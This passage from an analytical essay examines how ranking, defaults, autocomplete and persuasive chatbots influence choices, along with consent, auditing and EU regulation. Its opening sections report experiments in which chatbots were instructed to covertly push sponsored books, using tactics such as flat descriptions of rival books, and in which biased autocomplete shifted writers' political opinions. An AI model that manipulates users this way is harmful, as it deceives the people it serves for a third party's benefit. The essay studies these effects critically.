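| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34 percentage points. Both chatbots put sponsored books first, so that gap reflects what the models wrote. The five models did about equally well.

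The models praised almost every sponsored book, but what they wrote about the *other* books did more to predict success. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached warnings to its rivals or described them flatly, in a phrase that read like a genre label. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They seldom made plainly false claims. (The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations.)

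This is explicit direction that works partly by shaping the choice environment. An assistant could write a warm paragraph about Plan K and call Plan C "a standard fund". Dana can challenge anything in the paragraph, but she has almost nothing to challenge in "a standard fund", which may well be true.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had were asked to name the products they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%.

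The score therefore combines noticing that something is wrong with knowing what it is. When the chatbot persuaded people without labels or concealment, 22.3% reported bias, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. People who suspected the search engine were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Dividing the search engine's score of 2.9% by that accuracy implies that about 12% of its users reported bias. A similar share, 14.6%, suspected the concealed persuader, but they mostly named the right books.

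The concealed chatbot is a much better example of hidden influence than the search engine. It raised sponsored choices about 21 points above chance, and 85% of the people who used it reported no bias. People using the search engine chose sponsored books only 2.4 points more often than chance, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. There was hardly any influence for them to notice, so the search engine's very low score doesn't show that placement is an effective hidden influence.

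Concealment made the chatbot less effective. When concealing their persuasion, the models made fewer personal appeals and described rival books more fully, and sponsored choices fell by a third. A company that hides its persuasion may therefore persuade fewer people, though in this experiment hidden persuasion still worked far better than placement.

### Labels and second thoughts

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had enough participants to reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more, so labels may have a modest benefit. But more than half of the people who saw the warning and labels still took a sponsored book.

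Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's advice. A label identifies a sponsored product but doesn't counter the argument for it, and the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for labeled books, perhaps because some people saw the labels but didn't consider a disclosed promotion to be bias.

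Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. After that, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points among search users, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points with each persuasive chatbot, including the labelled one. People therefore seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

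People whom the models had talked into a book stood by their choice as often as people whom no one had tried to persuade, which shows that the two groups valued their books about equally. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, but that is a generous reading. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have been very attached to any book. When people learned how they had come to choose their book, the share who kept it fell five points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds.

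### An uneven contest

The experiment compared a mild form of shaping with a strong form of direction. The search engine only moved two books to the top of a page of ten results that already matched the person's search. It didn't preselect a book, leave out competing books or learn from anyone's clicks. If the researchers had put a sponsored book in each person's basket and let them remove it, shaping might have worked much better, as automatic enrolment does with pensions.

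Position also matters less among a handful of books than in a feed with thousands of posts, most of which people never reach.

The study also lasted only about eleven minutes and involved one cheap purchase with no money at risk. It gives little evidence of how a ranking affects people over months, or of whether a chatbot could persuade Dana to choose a pension as easily as a novel. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could make people either more trusting or more sceptical. They also think a real advertiser could do better than they did, because it would promote books to the people most likely to want them.

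### Finishing people's sentences

Autocomplete is harder to classify as shaping or direction. In two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026, 2,582 people wrote short essays on political questions. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant writing about the death penalty who typed "In my view," and was offered an ending saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Writers could accept a suggestion with the tab key or keep typing.

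The first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) used an assistant that favoured standardised tests in education. People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and their views shifted less. Roughly 30% of assistant users accepted no suggestions, but their views shifted too.

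The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with the assistant moved towards its side, unlike those without it. Telling participants about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

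Few people recognised the influence. About three-quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking.

A preprint of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect. Williams-Ceci offers three other explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these. The first two could apply even to people who accepted no suggestions, because reading the suggestions could still have changed what they wrote.

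Autocomplete mainly shapes the writer's environment. It suggests words for her to say to someone else, and it influences her through friction and timing, because she can accept the suggested sentence with a keystroke but has to type any other sentence herself. It is not a default, since a suggestion stays out of the essay if she ignores it. It also has something in common with advice, as the line about the Eighth Amendment gives a reason that she can check if she stops to think about it.

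The fixed list is closer to explicit direction, since it presents a case to a reader. On this classification, shaping did better than direction when both argued for the same side, the reverse of the result with books. But the difference may not be due to the mode. The suggestions also arrived while people were forming their views and responded to what each person had just typed. The list could do neither, and it couldn't answer objections as a chatbot can. No group in the study discussed the question with a chatbot, so the experiments don't show whether autocomplete would do better than a conversation.

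### Ranked pages and spoken answers

An older line of research compares rankings with single answers. It began in 2015 with a paper on what the psychologist Robert Epstein calls the *search engine manipulation effect*, the tendency of biased search results to change the minds of undecided people. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from the same research programme, describes five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and reports shifts in voting preferences of between 20% and 80%.

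Those percentages measure growth in the number of people on the favoured side, so they are larger than the net change as a share of the whole group. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) applied the method to subjects other than elections. In its experiment on attitudes to AI, the number of people who preferred the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 after searching. The paper reports this as a shift of 25.0%, but the net change was 31 people, or about 13% of the group. The reported shifts were 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

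Epstein and colleagues used the same measure when they tested answer boxes and spoken answers on American participants, using Australian elections. A biased ranking alone produced a shift of 44.1%. Adding an answer box with the same bias raised the shift to 48.7%, not a significant increase. When the search results were balanced and only the box was biased, the shift was 38.6%. In a separate experiment with a simulated voice assistant, one spoken answer produced a shift of 43.8%, and six answers favouring the same candidate produced 65.8%.

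So a single spoken answer had about as much effect as a page of biased results. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different elections and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

Bias was also harder to notice in the single answer. After one answer, 4.9% of people complained of bias, compared with 19.7% of those who saw the biased ranking. After six one-sided answers, 40.7% complained. When the researchers made the second of the six favour the other candidate, complaints fell to 7.1%, while the shift was still 50.0%. The share of people who suspected bias was probably higher than these figures, because the researchers asked only whether anything had bothered them and then searched the replies for words such as "bias".

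The shifts are less alarming than their size suggests, because participants knew almost nothing about the candidates. One of the answers told them that one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. An American with no other information could reasonably prefer the first. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, three rounds of biased answers from the same simulated assistant raised the shift to 98.6%. That figure measures the influence of one source without competition, but real voters also have friends, newspapers and the other side's adverts.

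### Order or reading

Epstein and Li arranged thirty results over five pages, from one side of the question to the other, so anyone who stopped after the first page read mostly one side. Their participants may have given extra weight to the top results or simply believed what they read. Other researchers have tested why biased rankings work.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations by limiting the list to ten results, five supporting a claim (such as that zoos should exist) and five opposing it. They varied only the order, from well mixed to completely sorted. The 364 participants changed their views by about the same amount whatever the order, which suggests that rankings influence people mainly by determining what they read.

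However, the researchers measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. Suppose a mixed list moves half its readers one point towards zoos and half one point away, while a sorted list moves everyone one point towards zoos. The average distance is one point in both cases, so this measure would miss the effect of the sorting.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) also varied the order of up to ten results. The ranking's bias predicted opinion changes only among people who clicked through to the articles, which fits the explanation based on reading.

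Independent research also supports the effect of answer boxes. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) showed 182 people a highlighted answer above a balanced list of results. They kept the same four results at the top for each topic but varied which one came first and appeared as the answer. On a seven-point scale, people moved 0.55 of a point towards the claim when the answer supported it and 0.28 of a point away when the answer opposed it. Of the 99 people who hadn't already used the answer's type of argument, about a third used it afterwards.

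The opposing views were directly underneath, but only 17.6% of participants clicked on any result. A highlighted answer is both a strong form of placement and a statement, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects. It does show that an answer can sway people who have the other side's case on the same screen, though the effect is far smaller than the percentages from Epstein's experiments suggest.

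### Strength, noticing and resistance

The studies disagree about which mode is stronger. In the book experiment, the chatbot's persuasion influenced people much more than the search engine's placement did. In Epstein's, a spoken answer had about as much influence as a biased ranking, and in the autocomplete study, autocomplete had more influence than a plain list of arguments. One explanation that fits most of these results is that influence depends on how much one-sided material people take in as they make up their minds. The persuasive chatbot wrote every description its users read, while the search engine changed only the order of the books. Epstein's rankings controlled which pages people were likely to open, and autocomplete put its arguments into the essay as people wrote it. If this is right, a ranking that decides what people read could influence them as much as a persuasive chatbot,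 but one that only reorders a short list will not.

Placement had the lowest detection scores in the book experiment, but the concealed chatbot and the spoken answers showed that influence through words can be nearly as hard to notice. Detection also depends heavily on the task. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products. Despite the title, about 61% noticed, probably because steering is easier to spot when there is only one rival product to disparage. The assistant still swayed those who noticed, although it had more effect on those who didn't. About 36% of all participants would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other product.

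The evidence on whether noticing bias protects people from it is mixed. In one of Epstein's experiments, people who noticed a biased ranking shifted more than those who didn't (68.8% versus 39.5%). With a biased answer box above balanced results, those who noticed shifted less (12.5% versus 44.4%). Epstein and colleagues attribute the first result to habit, since people learn from thousands of simple searches that the top result is usually right. But people who read more of the one-sided pages would also have had more chance to spot the bias and to be convinced by it. The experiments didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias, so neither comparison shows whether noticing it changed how much people shifted.

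Randomly assigned warnings are better evidence, and they did not significantly reduce the influence in either the book or the autocomplete experiments. But in the study of perceived political bias, people who came to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive. Warnings may work better when they give people a reason to distrust the adviser as a whole, and when people are judging its argument rather than writing their own. A small "Sponsored" label beside Plan K meets neither condition, and Dana could easily read it and still be talked into the plan.

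## Whether people can consent to a designed environment

If Dana reads a "Sponsored" label beside Plan K and takes the plan anyway, the company might say she consented to its influence. Whether she did depends on what "consent" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Four things called consent

Dana might consent to each act of influence as it happens, or consent in advance to a system that will influence her later. People might infer that she consents because she stays when she could leave. Or she might endorse an influence afterwards, once she has learned about it.

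People can fairly easily consent to each piece of advice. Dana asks a question, knows that the reply may sway her, and can stop reading. But asking doesn't mean she has agreed to a commission she doesn't know about, or to arguments tailored to her income. Consenting to each act of ranking is harder. Dana can do so when there are nine plans and the sorting rule is printed, but a video feed places hundreds of videos a day, and she never sees the ones it left out.

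Rankings are better suited to consent in advance. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, sees little wrong with a dieter rearranging his own fridge, or with someone choosing a partner who will nudge him or a job at an openly paternalistic company. Dana could likewise tell her assistant to always sort plans by fee, and she would know what she was agreeing to because the rule will work the same way next year. A hypernudge that learns from her clicks may later do things that nobody could have described to her when she agreed.

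When an AI system is hard to leave, staying with it is weak evidence that a person consents to its directives or to how it shapes their choices. The evidence is even weaker for rankings, because nobody leaves over an influence they haven't noticed.

People can endorse either mode of influence afterwards, but that is too late to give permission. The influence may also have produced the endorsement, if a system has changed the meta-preferences Dana uses to judge it. Bovens suggests two checks on whether a nudge has really changed what someone prefers. The new choice should fit the person's other preferences, and it should last after the nudge is gone. He uses the fable of the fox who loses his appetite for grapes he can't reach. If the fox still likes juicy fruit in general, or goes back to eating grapes once somebody lowers the vine, his preference hasn't really changed.

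By these checks, Dana's endorsement of Plan K would count for more if she also looked for low fees elsewhere and would pick K again from an unordered list. But her endorsement would also pass both checks if a recommender had permanently changed all her tastes. Bovens accepts that people can have genuine preferences they didn't acquire autonomously, though he admits this makes him slightly nervous when the nudge went against what they saw as their own interest.

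### What a watchful person could see

Bovens developed his account of transparency from a puzzle about Thaler and Sunstein, who accept the rearranged cafeteria but reject subliminal messages, even ones the government has announced. Telling people what kind of influence to expect provides what Bovens calls *type interference transparency*, and a government can do this equally well for either technique. He concludes that nudges must also have *token interference transparency*, which means that people can recognise each instance. Diners can see that the salad comes first, but viewers can't see a picture of a happy carrot-eater spliced into a television programme. Permission to use such pictures would therefore let the government use the technique for other purposes, and it could insert adverts for itself before the next election.

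Bovens requires only that a watchful person could work out what the designer is doing and expose it, a standard that Schmidt borrows from him. He doesn't ask for a notice beside every dish, because he suspects that these techniques "work best in the dark". The standard protects the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them. Bovens also considers whether watchdogs with special equipment could do this instead, but thinks people would still want to be able to unmask the manipulation themselves.

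A company can easily give general notice of a personalised feed by stating in one sentence that it orders posts by how likely each user is to respond. Even that notice may not reach people, since *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) cites studies in which fewer than half of users in Germany, Britain and the United States knew that algorithms curate their feeds.

Giving users a useful notice for each item is much harder. Nobody would read three hundred of them, and a post's position depends on all the posts ranked below it, most of which the user never sees. "You watched similar videos" may be just as true of a hundred videos the app left out. A notice about one item may also fail to reveal the purpose of the whole sequence, such as when the app gave Dana a taste for videos of type B.

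Bovens's standard puts this kind of feed closer to the subliminal pictures than to the cafeteria. Dana can tell that an algorithm ranks her feed and guess that the company wants her to keep watching, but then she knows only the type of influence. Researchers have exposed particular effects using browser extensions and large samples, which are the modern version of special equipment. Advice does better on this standard because Dana can see every sentence, although she may not be able to tell whose interest a sentence serves.

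### Experiments on disclosed defaults

Psychologists have tested Bovens's suspicion that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, mostly by studying defaults. In these experiments, every participant gets the same preselected option, and some also get a message about it. Some messages mention only that there is a default, while others explain its purpose, the psychology behind it or who chose it.

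*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews these experiments. Many involved real choices, such as giving to charity or agreeing to extra work for researchers, and most found that disclosure made no significant difference. In one exception, the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default. In a few others, at least one version of the message made people more likely to go along, a result *Transparency effects on policy compliance* also reports. The evidence on placement is more limited but similar. Disclosure had no detectable effect when researchers listed products in order of carbon footprint, or in two field studies that put healthier food in better positions.

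*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 estimates from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used only studies that included a group with no nudge, and methods of correcting for publication bias gave conflicting results. Of the 117 estimates, 103 concerned defaults, and only two came from outside laboratory or online studies. The findings suggest that disclosure rarely makes a default ineffective in low-stakes experiments, but it is much less certain whether the same is true for a pension.

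In *Default Nudges* (2023), Michaelsen and Sunstein went further and declared Bovens's conjecture "falsified", in a passage that Bruns and colleagues quote. But Michaelsen's later review gives a reason for caution, because many participants didn't take in the disclosure message. In several studies, about half or fewer could identify its content from a short list of answers. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default and almost 60% noticed a disclosed one, so many people in the "transparent" group still missed it. The message can also be a nudge itself. One disclosure had a larger effect alone than the default it described, though the difference may have been due to chance.

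### Vindication or failure

If people do understand the message and keep the default anyway, defenders of nudging take this as vindication, because it suggests that the default's effect never depended on ignorance. The Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics gives the example of an electricity bill with a frowning face for customers who use more than their most efficient neighbours. A customer can know what the face is for and still decide to use less, because she cares how her use compares with theirs. A default can work similarly if people read it as a recommendation and trust whoever made it.

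Critics can take the same result as a failure of disclosure. If people kept the default out of inertia, they still have to fill in the form to opt out after being told about inertia. In *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*, the philosopher Chris Mills (2015) discusses Riccardo Rebonato's version of the objection that a right to opt out is worth little when inertia is strong. Mills replies that there is a conflict only when the default runs against what the person wants, because she has no wish to escape a default that helps her towards her own goals. This is a fair reply for people whose goals the default serves, but the people who need the opt-out are the ones whose goals the designer got wrong.

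The experiments mostly can't settle this dispute, because they compare how many people keep the default, not which people do. Suppose 100 employees find Plan K already ticked, and on reflection 60 would want it and 40 would not. Without disclosure, 80 keep it, of whom 50 want it and 30 don't. (The other ten who would want it unticked the box out of suspicion.) With disclosure, 80 again keep it, but now they include all 60 who want it and only 20 who don't. The average effect of disclosure is zero, yet 20 more people end up with what they want. The average effect would also be zero if the same 80 people kept the plan in both cases, but then disclosure would have changed no one's choice.

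In one experiment in Michaelsen's review, people imagined acquiring a flat, and disclosure made them less likely to take preselected luxury extras but not preselected environmentally friendly ones. This hints that disclosure may help people resist only the defaults that serve somebody else, though a single hypothetical scenario is thin evidence. However, sponsored labels failed to protect book buyers from a persuasive chatbot, which suggests that disclosure may not help people resist influence that serves somebody else.

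### Approving of nudges

Surveys generally find that people approve of most nudges. Yamazaki's *An Empirical Study for the Acceptance of Original Nudges and Hypernudges* summarises earlier surveys in which people in 15 countries judged the same 15 interventions. Average approval was about 68% to 75% in many Western democracies, around 80% in Brazil, South Africa, China and South Korea, and about 60% in Denmark, Hungary and Japan.

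People also tend to prefer open direction to shaping. Michaelsen cites a survey in which Americans gave more support to telling employees about the benefits of a basic medical plan than to enrolling them in it automatically. This is one of the few direct comparisons between direction and shaping with the same goal.

Yamazaki then asked 1,192 people in Japan about 16 policies, in an ordinary version or a version in which AI would use personal data.

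| Policy | Approved of ordinary version | Approved of AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie labels | 86.2% | 51.3% |
| Campaign against childhood obesity | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Automatic security software, with opt-out | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Subliminal health messages in cinemas | 41.8% | 55.0% |
| Meat-free day in public institutions | 30.7% | 27.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 58.3% | 50.4% |

Approval was lower on average for the AI versions, but not for all of them. Respondents approved of subliminal messages more when AI personalised them. This is unlikely to be a real preference, so some respondents may not have pictured what the question described. The meat-free day, the policy closest to a mandate because it removes an option for a day, was the least popular in both versions. That fits the claim that people prefer nudges to compulsion, but respondents may only have objected to going without meat.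 A proper test would ask about a nudge and a mandate with the same aim.

Even overwhelming approval would not amount to consent. A patient can approve of a hospital's surgery programme without agreeing to an operation. Someone answering a survey judges a policy just after the question has explained its purpose, and usually as it would apply to everybody. Dana gets no such explanation when she meets the ticked box, and it applies to her personally. Psychologists have also found that people tend to think influence works mainly on others, which makes it easier to approve of.

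Consent also has to come from each person, so majority approval doesn't establish it. If 58% of people support a policy, the other 42% have not agreed to it. A democracy may still adopt the policy, as it does with taxes, and Bovens's watchful-person test is meant to protect those who objected. A company can't appeal to a vote in this way. Michaelsen and Sunstein also point out that there is very little information about whether people who have experienced a default feel manipulated by it.

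### Who turns the algorithm off

Whether people use a real opt-out might be better evidence of consent than what they say in surveys. In 2016 Twitter, now X, made an algorithmic timeline the default. Users had protested under the hashtag "#riptwitter", but Fortune's *Twitter's feed is no longer live* (2016) reported an opt-out rate in the "low single digits". IBTimes UK's *Twitter timeline change* later put it at 2%, but acknowledged that some people might not have known where the switch was.

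In 2023, 24% of the Americans in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues said they were already using X's chronological feed. By then the two feeds were separate tabs, which probably made switching easier. But these were regular users who had joined a survey panel, and the platform had changed in many other ways since 2016, so the 24% can't be attributed to the new design alone.

In the survey for *Contesting personalized recommender systems*, 19.4% of 6,217 people in six countries said they would choose a feed that wasn't personalised, and another 24.7% didn't know. People who knew more about how recommendation algorithms work were more likely to want to opt out. People may not act on these intentions, but the only alternative offered was content in random order, and more might have chosen a feed with the newest posts first.

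Low uptake of the chronological feed suggests that few users dislike the algorithm enough to look for the switch, so the risk of losing them to the other feed puts little pressure on a company. Some users may well prefer the algorithm. When Gauthier and colleagues moved chronological users to the algorithmic feed, 82.1% used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, though people can use something more without approving of it.

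Low uptake doesn't show that the other 98% consented. The algorithmic feed is the default, so inertia keeps people on it just as it keeps them in a pension plan whose box was pre-ticked. Treating low uptake as consent assumes that keeping a default expresses a choice, which is the point in dispute.

Companies can also make the alternative tiresome to use. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained with three other groups that Meta had made its non-algorithmic feed counter-intuitive to choose and impossible to set as the default. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes how Facebook and Instagram return users to the personalised feed at the start of every session. A Dutch court found that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". A user who gave up switching after a few days would look in Meta's records like someone satisfied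 with the personalised feed.

Dutch users have been able to keep a chronological feed since January 2026, following that ruling, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. Comparing Dutch uptake before and after the change, and with uptake in countries that still have the old design, would show how much the obstacles had lowered it. Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the control, and many may not. RTTNews' *Instagram rolls out new Your Algorithm controls for U.S. Reels users* reports that Meta sees its newer feed controls mainly as reassurance for people who will rarely use them.

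A better test would randomly assign new users to start on one feed or the other and make switching equally easy from both. If 2% left each feed, the company would learn little except that people tend to stay with the default. If 2% left the algorithmic feed but 60% left the chronological one, it would have good evidence that people want the algorithm. The company could also ask every new user to choose, with neither option preselected.

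Even then, an on-off switch lets people accept or refuse only the whole ranking. A user may be happy for an app to learn that she likes cycling but not that she lingers on posts that make her angry, and the switch gives her no way to say so. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* describes a proposal for several recommenders with different aims, including an "explorer" that offers news from unfamiliar territory and a "diplomat" that offers news from the other political side. A user who chose the diplomat would be consenting in advance to a purpose she understands, though she would still have to trust that the feed serves it.

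## What auditors and the law can see of each mode

Suppose Dana ends up in Plan K and complains to a regulator. If the assistant told her that K had the lowest fees, an official can check that statement against the fee table in minutes. If the assistant only listed K first, all she can provide is a screenshot of the list, which proves very little because one of the nine plans had to be first.

To build a case from the order of the list, the official needs to know what Dana saw, what she would have seen if K had paid no commission, and what she would have chosen then. The screenshot shows only the first. For the second, the official needs other lists to compare with hers, and for the third, other people who saw those lists.

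The sentence is also limited as evidence, because it shows what the assistant told Dana but not whether she would have picked K anyway. Finding that out also takes a comparison. Direction is easier to police mainly because a false claim about fees is wrong whether or not it changed anyone's mind, whereas the order of a list can't be false, although a label on it can.

### Finding out what else the system could have shown

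Auditors can make part of the comparison with test accounts. They open several accounts, give each one a different habit, such as lingering on sad videos, and record what the system recommends. Amnesty International did this with TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless stream of recommended videos. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Because auditors control what each account does, they can link a change in the feed to a habit. But a test account has no real user, so the method can't show how such a feed affects anyone.

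Browser extensions record what real people see and can also change it at random, as in the trial that moved hostile posts up and down on X. But they don't work in phone apps, the volunteers may not be typical users, and the platform may object. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers.

A platform can make a much better comparison by randomly assigning its users to different feeds. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, later used this group to measure which politicians the algorithm promoted. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

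TikTok had a control group too. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of about 10% of TikTok's users. The company withheld from them design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Withholding the changes gave TikTok the kind of comparison that outside auditors lack, but it left these users without a protection.

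Regulators can demand a company's records. When the European Commission investigated TikTok's feed, it obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible, since auditors mostly need to know what a system does with different users, which may not be clear from its code. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

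### Lists in bulk and conversations in private

A ranking system can be easier to examine than a chatbot if the auditor has inside access. Suppose the company behind Dana's assistant kept records of 100,000 requests, including the plans available and the order shown for each. An auditor could rerun every request with the commission on K set to zero. If K came first in 60% of the original lists but only 15% of the new ones, the commission explains most of its first-place rankings. The rerun wouldn't show how many customers chose K because of its position, but the company could find that out by showing the commission-free order to a small random group of customers.

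The test works only if the company recorded which plans were available. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the system left a plan out or never had it. The test also doesn't work for short lists that a language model composes without an inventory.

A conversation leaves a complete written record, but usually only the user and the company have it. There is good reason to keep it private, since people tell assistants about their debts, illnesses and marriages. If the assistant slants one conversation in 200, an auditor allowed to read 40 at random has an 82% chance of seeing no slanted ones. She would have to read about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and she would still have to recognise it as slanted.

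The company can search conversations in bulk by having other models rate them, as Anthropic did for the study by Sharma and colleagues. But the result depends on the rating model's judgement, whereas K's position in a list is just a number. Outsiders can also question a chatbot, posing as many different customers. These invented customers will usually have new accounts, while Dana's assistant may remember a year of conversations with her. The more an assistant adapts its advice to each person, the more auditors need the kinds of comparison they need for a feed.

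### Europe's rules for platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, deals mostly with shaping. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples are making one option more prominent when asking for a decision, repeatedly asking users to reconsider, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

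Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. (The Dutch ruling against Meta concerned how easily people could choose and keep such a version.) In Bovens's terms, these rules reveal the type of influence but not each instance of it.

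The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' mental health, and Article 40 lets regulators and approved researchers obtain data to study them. This helps with the problem of comparison, but records of what a platform showed people don't show what they would have seen under another ranking, unless the platform also ran an experiment or lets someone test its system. Regulators also have to enforce access. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for the misleading design of its blue check mark and partly for putting obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

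The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. An assistant that talks only to Dana probably falls outside that definition, so Article 25 wouldn't apply to either mode, whether the assistant listed K first or recommended it.

EU consumer law covers some of what the DSA misses. Since 2022 it has required traders to disclose payments made specifically for a higher position in search results. A regulator can enforce this rule without measuring how the position affected anyone, because the contract for the payment is enough evidence.

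### The cases on addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA over features that keep people scrolling, including infinite scroll, which it thought could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

The European Commission turned to Meta next, in July. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission preliminarily found that people could easily dismiss Meta's time-limit tools, and that its parental controls worked only for parents with enough expertise and patience. It wants Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce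 effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender focus less on engagement.

The November findings against TikTok went further because they concerned the ranking. Martin reports that officials said EU regulators had never directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Each might be harmless, but hundreds in a row could damage a vulnerable person's mental health. The Commission was therefore judging the sequence of videos, which no rule about individual videos could have covered.

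It also found that TikTok's remedies didn't work. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped having an effect after a while. According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, regulators want TikTok to give more weight to the preferences users state and stop relying on watch time. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already had direct control.

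These findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and respond, and the Commission can then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Meta findings came almost 26 months after the investigation opened. Dittmer blames the slow pace on a process that begins with platforms' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants companies to be required to prove that their designs are safe.

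The lack of clear standards also weakens the legal argument. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text in two proposals in autumn 2026. The cases against Meta and TikTok therefore rest on general duties to assess and reduce risk. Better access to data would help the Commission show what a feed does, but it wouldn't settle how much repetition the law allows.

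### A ban with a harm threshold, and two proposals

The EU's AI Act applies to more than platforms. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

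The ban applies equally to lists and sentences, but its conditions are hard to meet. Suppose K costs Dana an extra 0.5% of her savings every year. Over thirty years, that would leave a sum she invested today about 14% smaller, which a regulator might well consider significant. Steering someone towards a $7 book would not qualify. The recitals, which explain the Act's aims, mention harms that accumulate over time, so a long series of small losses might count. But the regulator would also have to show that Dana would otherwise have chosen differently, which is the hardest thing to learn from either a screenshot or a transcript. This requirement is also hard to apply to Benn and Lazar's stochastic manipulation, because the effect may be clear across a million people even if no one can tell which of them it changed.

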